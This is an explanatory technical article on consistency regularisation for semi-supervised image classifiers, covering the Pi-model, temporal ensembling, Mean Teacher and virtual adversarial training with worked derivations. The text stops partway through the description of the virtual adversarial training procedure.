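# Why output invariance under input perturbations is thought to reduce generalisation error: the Pi-model, virtual adversarial training and stochastic-transformation methods

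## Why would a model whose output ignores small changes make fewer errors on new data?

Consistency regularisation is a family of methods for training classifiers, which are machine-learning models that sort inputs such as photographs into classes. During training, the model receives two or more altered copies of one input, and the training objective includes a consistency penalty that grows with the difference between its outputs on those copies. A perturbation is any change made to an input before it reaches the model, such as added noise, a crop, a rotation, or a small change computed to move the output as far as possible. The best-known versions are the stochastic-transformation loss, the Π-model (Pi-model) and virtual adversarial training, all from the mid-2010s. More recently, *CatchMonitor* (2026) applied the idea in a system that quantifies discarded fish from images, few of them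 labelled, and *Inconsistency-Aware Minimization* (2026) built a newer penalty that also needs no labels.

A classifier gives each input a probability for every class and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts its parameters using labelled inputs, for which a person has recorded the correct class. Users care about the generalisation error, which is the model's expected error on new inputs from the same distribution as its training data. The generalisation gap is this error minus the error on the training data. A large neural network can fit nearly every labelled training example and still have a wide gap, especially when there are few examples.

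Labelled examples are often few because labels cost money. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, took a great deal of manual work. Even so, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, judged its thousand or so images per category barely enough to keep a large network from overfitting. Unlabelled images are cheap, so semi-supervised learning trains on a few labelled inputs together with many unlabelled ones. Ouali, Hudelot and Tami (2020), in *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, put the labelled share at perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the data. The natural comparison is the supervised baseline, which is the same model trained on the labelled inputs alone.

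Researchers often test these methods on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, horses and airplanes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has close-ups of house numbers at the same size, 73,257 for training and 26,032 for testing, and the task is to name the digit at the centre. Researchers hide most of the training labels, keeping for example 4,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000, and treat the remaining training images as unlabelled.

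Ordinary training already makes heavy use of perturbations. Data augmentation trains the model on randomly transformed copies of the inputs and keeps the original labels. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so the same input can produce different outputs on two passes. Sajjadi et al. started from the observation that these common techniques make a network's predictions for a single image vary, and that this variation can be measured even if the image has no label.

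### From disagreement to error

A photograph of a cat shifted two pixels to the left is still a photograph of a cat. If a classifier returns "cat" for the original and "dog" for the shifted copy, at least one answer is wrong, and this is clear even without knowing what the photograph shows. Disagreement between the two outputs therefore reveals error on unlabelled inputs, and training can reduce it by gradient descent, like any other loss. If the disagreement comes from error, removing it ought to remove error, and the improvement ought to carry over to new data because the unlabelled inputs come from the same distribution as future ones.

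The papers that introduced these methods give much the same argument. Sajjadi and colleagues accept that predictions may vary from pass to pass, but argue that they should stay the same because "each sample is assigned to only one class". Laine and Aila (2016), in *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, run each training input through the network twice and note that the difference between the two outputs "can be seen as an error in classification", because the original input was the same. Tarvainen and Valpola (2017), in *Mean teachers are better role models*, point out that when a percept changes slightly, people usually still take it to be the same object. De Sa (1993) had already used the idea in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data*, training separate networks on different sensory modalities and minimising the disagreement between them, which she called "a sensible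 approximation" to minimising misclassifications when labels are missing.

If a model gives different labels to an input and its perturbed copy, at least one label must be wrong, provided that each input has a single true label and the perturbation does not change it. The second condition, called label preservation, fails when, say, a rotation turns a 6 into a 9. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) includes this condition in its definition of a valid augmentation, requiring every copy that the transformation can produce to share the original's true label. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) uses the same logic to test models whose answers nobody can grade, such as networks that evaluate chess positions. If the true answers for two inputs must be related in a certain way and the model's answers are not, at least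 one of the model's answers is incorrect, even if no one can tell which.

Training has to remove the errors that such a test finds. Making two outputs agree does not guarantee this, because they can agree on a wrong answer.

### What the disagreement rate can prove

The deductive part of the argument fits in one inequality. Draw an input x with true label y, and let x′ be its perturbed copy. Write h(x) for the predicted class, and define three probabilities:

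- E₀, the error on originals, is the probability that h(x) ≠ y.
- E₁, the error on copies, is the probability that h(x′) ≠ y.
- D, the disagreement rate, is the probability that h(x) ≠ h(x′).

Label preservation enters in the definition of E₁, which scores the copy against the original's label. If h(x) and h(x′) both equal y, they equal each other. So a disagreement can occur only where at least one of the two predictions is wrong, and the probability that at least one of two events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Hence

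D ≤ E₀ + E₁.

Suppose a classifier gives different classes to 12% of unlabelled photographs and their shifted copies. Then the two error rates add up to at least 12%, so their average is at least 6%, and we can calculate this without any labels. But generalisation error concerns the originals, and the classifier could be perfect on those and wrong on 12% of the copies. The 6% bound applies to the originals only to the extent that the copies are about as hard to classify, which is plausible for a shift of two pixels and much less so for heavy noise.

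The two sides of the inequality differ only because of inputs that the classifier gets wrong twice. An input with exactly one wrong prediction adds equally to both sides. If both predictions are wrong in the same way, the input adds two errors to the right-hand side and nothing to the left. If the two wrong answers differ, it adds two errors to the right and one disagreement to the left. Most of the gap therefore comes from errors that the classifier repeats.

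The extreme case is a classifier that outputs "cat" for every input. Its output never changes under perturbation, so D is zero, but its error on CIFAR-10 is 90% because the ten classes are equally common. Its generalisation gap is also zero, since its error on the training data is just as high. A classifier that makes no errors on originals or copies must give each original and its copies the same label. Consistency is necessary for accuracy in this sense, but it is far from sufficient.

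*Co-Validation*, a 2004 study of error estimation by Madani, Pennock and Flake, relates the disagreement between two independently trained models to their error on a two-class problem. If a model drawn at random has probability e of being wrong on a given input, two such models disagree there with probability 2e(1 − e), since one must be right and the other wrong. The formula requires only that the two predictions be independent, so it also holds for one model and two independently perturbed copies of an input, with e now the chance of error on a random copy. The disagreement probability peaks at one half when e = 0.5 and is zero when e = 1, even though the model is then always wrong on that input. For an input with e = 0.6, the disagreement probability is 0.48, and training can bring it to zero by moving e down to 0 or up to 1. The penalty does not favour the correct direction, which in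 practice has to come from the labelled examples and whatever the network has already learned from them.

A learner can have low training error and low disagreement but still have high error on new inputs. Madani and colleagues give the example of a learner that memorises its training data and outputs a constant everywhere else. In their experiments with support vector machines, naive Bayes and logistic regression, disagreement did not tend to underestimate error wildly, so this counterexample may have little bearing on learners that people actually use.

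More recent evidence for deep networks is stronger. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) compares the predictions of pairs of networks on unlabelled test images, where both networks in a pair were trained on the same data with different random seeds. If each network has error ε, the disagreement rate could lie anywhere between 0 and 2ε. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and the hundred-class CIFAR-100 it was close to ε, with test error typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. The paper also proves that disagreement and test error are equal on average if the collection of networks produced by different runs is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the actual class frequencies. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) replies that calibration can deteriorate as disagreement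 rises, which is when estimating error from disagreement would be most useful, and that checking calibration on a new dataset requires labels.

Even if this result holds fully, it supports the consistency penalty only indirectly. The networks in those pairs were trained separately, and no term in their objective rewarded agreement. Disagreement may stop tracking error once training is designed to reduce it. For example, a classifier that gives every input the same output eliminates disagreement without learning to tell the classes apart.

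### The constant solution in practice

This problem arose in practice when these methods were developed. Laine and Aila raise the weight of the penalty slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the training data, so that the labelled examples dominate at the start. They report that with a faster increase, the network easily gets stuck in a degenerate solution with no meaningful classification. Sajjadi and his co-authors note that their penalty places no restriction on any single output and so allows trivial solutions, and they add a second term that pushes each output towards exactly one class. Tarvainen and Valpola describe a milder problem, which they call confirmation bias. The model generates its own targets on unlabelled inputs, and these may be wrong. If they carry too much weight, the penalty for inconsistency outweighs the penalty for misclassification and the model stops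 learning anything new.

The inequality also differs from the methods in that it concerns only predicted classes, whereas the penalties usually compare full lists of class probabilities, which Laine and Aila call "a much stronger requirement". Suppose the penalty in a two-class problem is the sum of squared differences in probability. Outputs of 95% and 60% for "cat" give the same prediction and a penalty of 0.245. Outputs of 51% and 49% give opposite predictions but a penalty of 0.0008, about three hundred times smaller. A falling penalty therefore does not always mean fewer disagreements. Much of the penalty's effect is to make the model's probabilities vary less around inputs whose predicted class would not have changed. Whether that helps is a separate question from whether disagreement reveals error.

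### Smoothing and the spread of labels

Explanations of the benefit often blur two different claims. Xie and colleagues state in consecutive sentences that the procedure makes the model smoother with respect to changes in the input, and that it gradually propagates label information from labelled examples to unlabelled ones.

The smoothing claim concerns the shape of the function. A flexible model that passes through a handful of labelled points can do almost anything between them, and a penalty on local variation rules out the wilder possibilities. For small random noise the effect has an exact form. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, considered a network with outputs yₖ trained by squared error, added zero-mean noise of variance η² to each coordinate xᵢ of the input, and expanded the outputs in powers of the noise. The result is the ordinary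 error plus η² times a correction. Part of the correction involves second derivatives multiplied by the difference between output and target, and this part vanishes, to the order of the approximation, at the function that minimises the total. What remains is

½ × the average over inputs of Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²,

a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The target has dropped out of this expression, so unlabelled inputs are enough to compute it. Smoothing of this kind could lower error even where every training input has a label, provided that the true function really is flat where the penalty makes the model flat.

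Flatness alone does not determine which class the model should assign to an unlabelled region. The propagation claim, which could be true without the flatness claim and vice versa, is that consistency spreads labels to nearby unlabelled inputs. Suppose a labelled photograph of a cat and an unlabelled photograph have perturbed copies that are nearly identical. Training the model to give each photograph and its copy similar outputs can extend the label to the unlabelled photograph, and then to further neighbours. This requires chains of small perturbations to link inputs of the same class without crossing into another. The usual assumption, which Ouali and colleagues call the cluster assumption, is that inputs in one dense cluster probably share a class, so the boundary between classes should run through sparsely populated regions. They illustrate it with two interlocking crescents of points,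 with only three points labelled in each. The six labels leave the boundary ambiguous, but the unlabelled points show where the empty space lies. If propagation is the main source of the gain, the gain should be large when labels are scarce and shrink as they become plentiful.

Smoothing came first. In *Tangent Prop* (1991), Simard, Victorri and colleagues trained a digit recogniser with a penalty on the derivative of its output along chosen distortions, such as small translations and rotations. They cautioned that the right answer is invariant only under small distortions. Bishop's analysis of random noise followed in 1995. In *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles* (2014), Bachman, Alsharif and Precup extended the idea from noisy inputs to noise inside the network, on the intuition that models robust to noise should generalise better. They treated the versions of a network that dropout generates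 as related models and penalised differences among their outputs. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with every label available, this agreement penalty gave 1.08% error, compared with 1.05% for standard dropout, although the classification loss was never applied to the perturbed networks. Because the penalty needed no labels, they could also apply it to unlabelled digits. In *Semi-Supervised Learning with Ladder Networks* (2015), Rasmus, Valpola and colleagues ran each input through a network once clean and once with noise at every layer, and trained a decoder to recover the clean activations from the noisy ones. Constant activations are the easiest to recover, so they normalised each layer to exclude them. Laine and Aila present the Π-model as a simplification of one variant of this design, without the decoder and with equal noise on both passes. They also present it as a special case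 of the loss that Sajjadi and his co-authors had published shortly before.

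## What do the stochastic-transformation loss and the Pi-model penalise?

Sajjadi and colleagues pass every training input through the network n times. Before pass j they apply a random transformation Tʲ, such as a crop or a rotation. During the pass, dropout and random pooling alter the network itself. A pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch of the image's internal representation, and their version picks the patches at random, which stretches the image slightly. Each pass yields a list of class probabilities, fʲ. The transformation/stability loss adds up the squared distances between all pairs of lists:

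L = Σ_{j<k} ‖fʲ(Tʲ(x)) − fᵏ(Tᵏ(x))‖²,

where ‖v‖² is the sum of the squared entries of v.

The sum has six terms when n = 4 and ten when n = 5. Sajjadi and colleagues found five passes best, but used four in one of their two software frameworks, where the batch size of 128 is not divisible by five. The difference was insignificant in practice. More passes require more computation per step, though training then needed fewer epochs (full runs through the training data).

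The variation between passes can come from the input, the network or both. The MNIST experiments used unaltered images, so all the variation came from dropout and pooling. One set of SVHN experiments used neither, so the outputs differed only because of random crops and rotations of up to 20 degrees. The loss lowered test error in both settings.

The sum over pairs equals n times the total squared distance of the n lists from their average, f̄. The loss therefore measures how widely the predictions spread around their mean, and does not depend on where that mean lies.

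### The Π-model, step by step

The Π-model of Laine and Aila is the stochastic-transformation loss with n = 2, plus a schedule for the penalty's weight.

1. Take a minibatch B of 100 training images, most of them unlabelled.
2. Perturb each image: shift it by up to two pixels, mirror it or not at random, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.15. Run it through the network with dropout on, and call the output for image i zᵢ.
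3. Do this again with a new shift, new noise and new dropout, and call the output z̃ᵢ.
4. Compute the loss

   −(1/|B|) Σ_{labelled i} log zᵢ[yᵢ] + w(t) · (1/(C|B|)) Σ_{all i} ‖zᵢ − z̃ᵢ‖²,

   where zᵢ[yᵢ] is the probability of the correct class, C is the number of classes and w(t) is the weight in epoch t.
5. Adjust the parameters to lower this loss.

Suppose two passes of one image through a three-class network give the outputs (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The differences are 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.08. The Pi-model divides this sum by the number of classes, which gives about 0.027. The transformation/stability loss instead adds up the squared differences over all pairs of passes. A third pass with output (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) would add two pairs, each contributing 0.02, so the loss for all three passes would be 0.12.

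The gradient of the penalty pulls the two outputs towards each other equally. If nothing else constrained them, they would meet at the midpoint, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Both predictions would then be wrong if the image belongs to the second class.

Laine and Aila found that squared difference worked slightly but consistently better than cross-entropy, the loss they use for labels. Tarvainen and Valpola tried a range of measures from squared difference to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, and squared difference again worked best.

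Laine and Aila treat mirroring differently from the other perturbations. They make one random choice about mirroring for each pair of copies, so both copies face the same way and the penalty never compares an image directly with its mirror image. This enforces less invariance than mirroring each copy independently, but it gave an error about half a percentage point lower.

The weight is its maximum value multiplied by exp[−5(1 − T)²], where T rises from 0 to 1 over the first 80 of 300 epochs. The maximum is 100 · M/N, where M is the number of labelled inputs and N is the number of all training inputs. For CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the maximum is 8, so the weight starts at about 0.05 and is only 2.3 after 40 epochs.

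### What keeps the output from becoming constant

A constant output makes the consistency penalty zero but still incurs a loss on the labelled inputs. The best constant output on CIFAR-10 assigns probability 0.1 to each class, which gives a loss of −log 0.1 ≈ 2.30 per labelled image. With 4,000 labels, about 8 images in a minibatch of 100 are labelled. The formula divides their summed loss by 100, so the total loss is about 0.18.

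The penalty can be much larger than that. In the worst case, the network is certain of one class for the first copy and of another for the second, so the squared distance is 2. Dividing by the ten classes and multiplying by the full weight of 8 gives a penalty of 1.6. A network with erratic outputs might therefore reduce its loss faster by ignoring its input than by fitting the labels. The slow ramp-up of the weight guards against this. The factor M/N keeps the same balance when labels are scarcer, since the labelled term shrinks in the same proportion.

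Others have handled the balance differently. Ghosh and Thiery (2021), in *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained on the labelled inputs alone for a few epochs before switching the penalty on. They also averaged the penalty separately over labelled and unlabelled inputs, because the unlabelled inputs were far more numerous and dominated a single average. Tarvainen and Valpola tried a network with two output layers, one for the labels and one for consistency, and added a penalty that kept the two outputs close. When this penalty was moderately weak, the ramp-up became unnecessary, but performance fell when it was too weak.

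Another approach is to add a term that favours confident outputs. Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016), in *Mutual Exclusivity Loss for Semi-Supervised Deep Learning*, start from the condition that exactly one class is correct. As a logical formula this reads "class 1 and no other, or class 2 and no other", and so on. They replace "and" by multiplication, "not" by subtraction from one and "or" by addition, which gives an expression that gradient descent can handle:

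L_ME = −Σₖ fₖ Πₗ≠ₖ (1 − fₗ).

The mutual-exclusivity loss reaches its minimum of −1 when one class has probability one and the others zero. It is −0.58 for the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), −0.48 for (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), and −0.44 for three equal probabilities. "Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning" usually gives this loss a weight of 0.1 and the transformation/stability loss a weight of 1 when combining them.

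Entropy minimisation is older than the mutual-exclusivity loss and serves the same purpose. *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (Grandvalet and Bengio, 2004) added the average entropy of the predictions on unlabelled inputs to the loss. The entropy of a prediction f, −Σₖ fₖ log fₖ, is 0.80 for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), 0.94 for (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and zero when one class has probability 1. The two methods gave much the same error on SVHN and CIFAR-10, but mutual exclusivity did better on NORB, a set of stereo images in six classes, with 1% of the labels.

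Grandvalet and Bengio justify the term with an assumption about the data. Unlabelled inputs carry information about the classes only if the distribution of inputs is related to the labels, and they assume that the classes overlap little. A classifier that is confident on nearly all inputs must switch from predicting one class to another where few inputs lie. They also tested a case where this assumption is false, with the true boundary running through the middle of each cluster. The weight chosen for the term by cross-validation on held-out labelled data was close to zero, and the method did about as well as training on the labelled data alone.

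They also point out that the entropy term fails for functions that change abruptly between data points, since such a function can give confident outputs at every input and still be arbitrary. They therefore add a smoothness penalty. A consistency penalty can make the function smooth around the unlabelled inputs, while the entropy term discourages the flat, undecided outputs that consistency allows.

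The entropy and mutual-exclusivity terms rule out a constant solution only if its prediction is uncertain. A network that assigns probability 1 to "cat" for every image has zero entropy and the lowest possible mutual-exclusivity loss.

Results from DINO, a method that trains image networks without labels, support this. DINO trains a student network to match a teacher network's output on another view of the same image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) distinguishes two forms of collapse, in which the output is either uniform or dominated by one dimension, whatever the input. Sharpening the teacher's outputs, which makes them more confident, prevents uniform output but encourages a dominant dimension. Centring them, by subtracting an average, has the opposite effect. Removing either operation made training collapse. In the Π-model, which has no centring step,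 the labelled examples penalise giving the same answer for every input because they come from every class.

### Less noisy targets

In the Π-model, each output serves as the target for the other, and each depends on one random draw of noise and dropout. Suppose the target t for an output z is random but held constant when computing the gradient. If t̄ is the mean target, the average of ‖z − t‖² over t is ‖z − t̄‖² plus the variance of t, which does not depend on z. So on average gradient descent moves the output towards the mean target, and the noise only makes individual steps erratic. A better estimate of the mean would make the steps steadier.

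Temporal ensembling, also from Laine and Aila, obtains that estimate from earlier epochs. For every training input it stores a running average Z of past outputs and updates it once per epoch:

Z ← αZ + (1 − α)z, with α = 0.6.

The latest output has weight 0.4, the one before it 0.24, and the one before that 0.144. Because Z starts at zero, the early averages are too small, and dividing by 1 − αᵗ corrects this. After the first epoch, Z = 0.4z, and dividing by 0.4 gives z. If the network did not change and only the noise varied between epochs, the variance of the target would be (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of a single output, or a quarter of it. The network also needs only one pass per input instead of two, which makes training about twice as fast, but a list of class probabilities must be stored for every training input.

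Each stored target changes only once per epoch, so on a large dataset new knowledge takes long to enter the targets. Tarvainen and Valpola therefore average the network's weights. Their method, Mean Teacher, keeps a second copy of the network, the teacher, whose weights θ′ follow those of the trained network, the student:

θ′ₜ = αθ′ₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)θₜ.

This update happens after every training step. In most of the SVHN runs, α was 0.99 during the ramp-up and 0.999 afterwards, so the average covered roughly the last 100 steps and then the last 1,000. Early on, the student improves quickly and old weights make the average worse, while later a longer average helps. The penalty is the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's, each under its own noise, and the gradient changes only the student.

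Perturbations still matter when averaging is used. On SVHN with 250 labels, Mean Teacher performed badly with neither augmentation nor dropout, but either one was enough for passable results.

### From variance to the Jacobian

For the Π-model there is an exact expression for the expected penalty. Luo, Zhu and Pfister (2019), in *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, used the same penalty to train on data with many wrong labels. Write ξ and ξ′ for two independent draws of all the randomness: noise, augmentation and dropout. Expanding the square gives

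E‖f(x, ξ) − f(x, ξ′)‖² = 2E‖f(x, ξ)‖² − 2‖E f(x, ξ)‖² = 2 Σₖ Var[fₖ(x, ξ)].

The expected penalty is twice the variance of the prediction, summed over the classes. This holds for perturbations of any kind and any size.

For example, suppose a network returns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on half the draws and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on the other half. The first two probabilities each have variance 0.01 and the third has none, so twice the total variance is 0.04. The average penalty over pairs of draws is also 0.04, because half the pairs have different outputs and a penalty of 0.08, while the rest have identical outputs and no penalty.

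Mean Teacher's expected penalty is the sum of the student's variance, the teacher's variance and the squared distance between their mean predictions. The last term arises because the student and teacher have different weights. Training does not differentiate through the teacher, so the gradient reduces the student's variance and moves its mean prediction towards the teacher's.

For small Gaussian noise the variance depends only on the derivatives of the network. Add noise εz to one copy, where the entries of z are independent with mean zero and variance one, and leave the other copy clean. To first order,

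f(x + εz) − f(x) ≈ εJz,

where J is the Jacobian of the network at x. Output k changes by ε Σᵢ Jₖᵢzᵢ. Squaring this sum produces squares and cross terms. The cross terms average to zero because the noise entries are independent, and each zᵢ² averages to one. Hence

E‖f(x + εz) − f(x)‖² ≈ ε² Σₖ Σᵢ Jₖᵢ² = ε²‖J‖²_F.

The squared Frobenius norm ‖J‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of J. Athiwaratkun, Finzi and colleagues (2018) prove in *There Are Many Consistent Explanations of Unlabeled Data* that the penalty divided by ε² tends to the average of this squared norm over the inputs as ε goes to zero.

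If both copies receive noise, as in the Π-model, J multiplies the difference of two independent noise vectors. Each entry of that difference has variance two, so the limit doubles to 2‖J‖²_F, as Luo and colleagues derive. (A footnote in Athiwaratkun and colleagues gives the difference a scale of 2ε, where √2·ε is correct; 2ε would quadruple the penalty.)

This is the sum of squared derivatives that Bishop obtained for training with noise, except that here no target enters at any point.

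The network does not have to compute J, which for a CIFAR-10 image has 10 × 3,072 entries. Two forward passes with random noise give an unbiased estimate of its norm. For m inputs with k noise draws each, Athiwaratkun and colleagues calculate the variance of the estimate as

(1/m)(Var‖J‖²_F + (2/k) E‖JᵀJ‖²_F).

More draws per input shrink only the second part, while more inputs shrink both. So for a fixed number of passes, perturbing many inputs once is better than perturbing a few inputs many times.

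In a linear model, f(x) = Wx, the Jacobian is W, and the penalty becomes the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, also called ridge regularisation, which has long been used to limit overfitting. The penalty is the same for every x, so unlabelled inputs add nothing to it. They can help through this penalty only if the model is nonlinear or the perturbations depend on the input.

Converting scores into probabilities already adds some nonlinearity. In a two-class model with probability p for "cat", the derivative of p with respect to the input is p(1 − p) times the derivative of the score. The square of p(1 − p) is 0.0625 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0023 at p = 0.95, nearly 28 times smaller. A network can thus reduce the penalty either by flattening its scores or by moving the region where it is undecided away from the inputs. Where that region must move depends only on the positions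 of the inputs, whether or not they are labelled.

Dropout has a similar effect inside the network. *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (2020) approximates what dropout adds to an ordinary training loss as a sum over hidden layers, in which each term penalises the derivatives of the output with respect to one layer. The cross terms cancel here too, because the noise in different layers is independent.

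### Only the directions that the augmentation explores

Gaussian noise is equally likely to move an image in any direction in pixel space, and almost all of these directions lead to images that look like static. Researchers usually assume that realistic images lie near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A shifted or slightly rotated photograph stays near this surface.

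Ghosh and Thiery work out what the penalty becomes for such augmentations. Let ω be the random choice behind an augmentation, and let ε scale its strength, so that the augmented input is x + εD(x, ω) plus terms of order ε². The vector D is the direction in which the image starts to move. As ε goes to zero,

(1/ε²) E‖f(augmented x) − f(x)‖² → E‖J D(x, ω)‖² = trace(Γ JᵀJ),

where Γ is the covariance matrix of D, which has mean zero for symmetric augmentations. With Gaussian noise Γ is the identity and the formula returns ‖J‖²_F. With an augmentation that can move x only in certain directions, Γ is zero in all others, and derivatives in those directions cost nothing.

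Suppose an input has two coordinates, the output has derivatives a and b with respect to them, and an augmentation changes only the first coordinate. The penalty is then proportional to a². It does not limit b, so the classifier can rely on the second coordinate to any degree. Gaussian noise on both coordinates would give a penalty proportional to a² + b², which would suppress both derivatives even if the class depended only on the second coordinate.

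When the directions D evenly cover the whole tangent plane (the flat surface that touches the manifold at x), the penalty is the squared norm of the Jacobian along the manifold. Athiwaratkun and colleagues derive this by projecting Gaussian noise onto the tangent plane, and they regard standard augmentations as an approximate way to sample such noise.

The approximation is rough because horizontal shifts, vertical shifts, rotation and scaling give only four directions, whereas the manifold of natural images presumably has many more dimensions. Ghosh and Thiery conclude that richer augmentations, such as elastic deformations and nonlinear changes of pixel intensity, matter a great deal. They expect little from plain Gaussian noise, although they mention that it can reduce overfitting on medical scans, where speckle noise occurs naturally.

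An experiment tested this point on artificial data whose manifold was known exactly. A fixed random network mapped ten hidden coordinates to 100-dimensional inputs, and the Π-model learned from 10 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled inputs. The augmentation added noise to the hidden coordinates, so every copy lay exactly on the manifold. Test performance got worse when the noise was added to fewer of the ten coordinates. The classifier's output could still vary along the coordinates without noise.

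### When the transformation is large

The derivative formula describes very small perturbations, but those used in practice are often larger. For example, if an image has fine stripes that repeat every four pixels, a shift of two pixels, the largest that Laine and Aila apply, swaps the bright and dark stripes. The first-order approximation, which adds the shift times the derivative to the original, instead gives stripes about 3.3 times as strong as the original ones and displaced by less than a pixel. The approximation fails once the shift is comparable to the size of the detail. The formula doesn't apply to mirroring, because an image cannot be mirrored by a small amount.

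For large transformations, the penalty compares the outputs only at distant points. An output that rises and falls again between them has the same penalty as one that stays level, unless other random draws land in between. However, the transformed copies follow the curve of the manifold, whereas a derivative penalty flattens the function along a straight line that soon leaves the manifold. Ghosh and Thiery use this difference to explain why augmentation can work better than the Manifold Tangent Classifier, an earlier method that estimates the tangent directions from unlabelled data and penalises derivatives along them. Luo and colleagues' variance formula still applies because it assumes nothing about the size of the transformation, so a small penalty means that the output is nearly constant over most of what the augmentation can produce.

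Stronger augmentation therefore imposes a stronger constraint, which does not always improve generalisation. In Ghosh and Thiery's artificial problem, noise of size 0.03 in the hidden coordinates gave the same result as no penalty. With noise of size 1.0, equal to the spread within each class, the model also generalised poorly, although the copies stayed on the manifold. Ghosh and Thiery attribute this to the copies no longer resembling the training distribution. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), which examines DINO and its random crops, describes a related danger. If augmentation varies a feature as much as the data do, it can swamp the useful signal in that feature, and training then favours a network that ignores the feature.

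### Perturbed weights and flat minima

Dropout changes the network rather than the image, but the same first-order argument applies. Athiwaratkun and colleagues add noise εz to the weights w on one pass. As ε goes to 0, the penalty divided by ε² tends to ‖J_w‖²_F, the sum of the squared derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights.

This norm is related to the shape of the training loss around the final weights. For squared error, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, called the Hessian, has a trace of the form

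trace(H) = ‖J_w‖²_F + Σᵢ trace(∇²fᵢ)(fᵢ − yᵢ),

up to a constant factor. The second part contains the errors fᵢ − yᵢ and loses importance as the fit improves. If the network has p weights and one moves a small distance s away from the solution in a random direction, the loss rises on average by about s²/(2p) times the trace. A smaller penalty should therefore lead to a flatter minimum, that is, a solution around which the weights can change without much increase in loss. Many researchers treat flatness as a sign of good generalisation, on the reasoning that a solution which tolerates small changes in its weights depends less on the details of its training data.

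Athiwaratkun and colleagues then measured flatness on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Along the line between the weights at epochs 170 and 180, the low-error region was much wider for the Π-model and Mean Teacher than for the supervised baseline. The widths were comparable along random directions, which are the ones in the formula, and along the directions of steepest increase in loss. They consider random directions less informative because many of them leave the network's outputs unchanged, and suggest that the steepest directions show no benefit because training never perturbs the weights along them. When they gave the Π-model more unlabelled images, test accuracy improved steadily while the solutions became narrower along random directions, so flatness in the formula's sense cannot explain that improvement.

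## How does virtual adversarial training choose its perturbation?

Most random perturbations barely change a classifier's output, but perturbations in a few directions change it a great deal. By 2014 researchers had found that certain perturbations too small for a person to see could change the predictions of image classifiers, even those trained with random noise, random augmentation or weight penalties. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy then introduced adversarial training. For each labelled image, they computed the small perturbation that most reduced the probability of the correct class, and trained the network to predict the correct label for the perturbed image too. Their networks were less affected by such perturbations and also made fewer errors on ordinary images.

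Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, extended this idea to unlabelled inputs. They reason that smoothing a model equally in all directions makes little sense if its output changes quickly in one direction and slowly in the others. Their method finds the most sensitive direction at each input and smooths the model in that direction.

### The prediction as a stand-in for the label

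Adversarial training compares the output at the perturbed input with the true label. For an unlabelled input, Miyato and colleagues instead use the model's current prediction, which they call a "virtual" label, hence the method's name.

Write f(x) for the list of class probabilities at input x. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two such lists is

KL(f ‖ g) = Σₖ fₖ log(fₖ/gₖ),

which is zero when the lists are identical and positive otherwise. The virtual adversarial perturbation is the vector r, of length at most ε, that maximises KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + r)). The consistency penalty is the value of this divergence at the maximum, averaged over labelled and unlabelled inputs. Training adds it, with weight α, to the ordinary loss on the labelled inputs.

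Miyato and colleagues defend the substitution by saying that the prediction should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. But semi-supervised learning is meant for cases where there are few. If the prediction at x is wrong, the penalty trains the model to give the same wrong answer for nearby inputs.

### Finding the direction

For adversarial training, one gradient is enough. The loss against the true label usually has a slope at x, and a step along that slope raises it fastest. The KL divergence has no slope there: it is zero at r = 0 and can't be negative, so r = 0 is a minimum and the first derivative vanishes. The leading term is therefore of second order:

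KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + r)) ≈ ½ rᵀHr,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to r, taken at r = 0. Among vectors of length ε, this expression is largest along the top eigenvector of H. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. If λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue, the penalty is about ½ε²λ₁.

For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, or 9.4 million entries, and the computation needed to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of rows. Power iteration avoids this by starting from a random direction d and repeatedly replacing d with Hd, rescaled to length one. Each multiplication stretches the component along the top eigenvector most, so d turns towards that eigenvector unless d started exactly perpendicular to it.

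The product Hd does not require H either. A second derivative is the rate at which a gradient changes, and the gradient at r = 0 is zero. So the gradient of the divergence at a tiny step ξd, divided by ξ, approximates Hd. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to 10⁻⁶ and use a single iteration, which gives this procedure for each input in a minibatch:

1. Draw a random direction d of length one.
2. Compute the divergence between the outputs at x and x + ξd, and backpropagate to get its gradient with respect to the perturbation.
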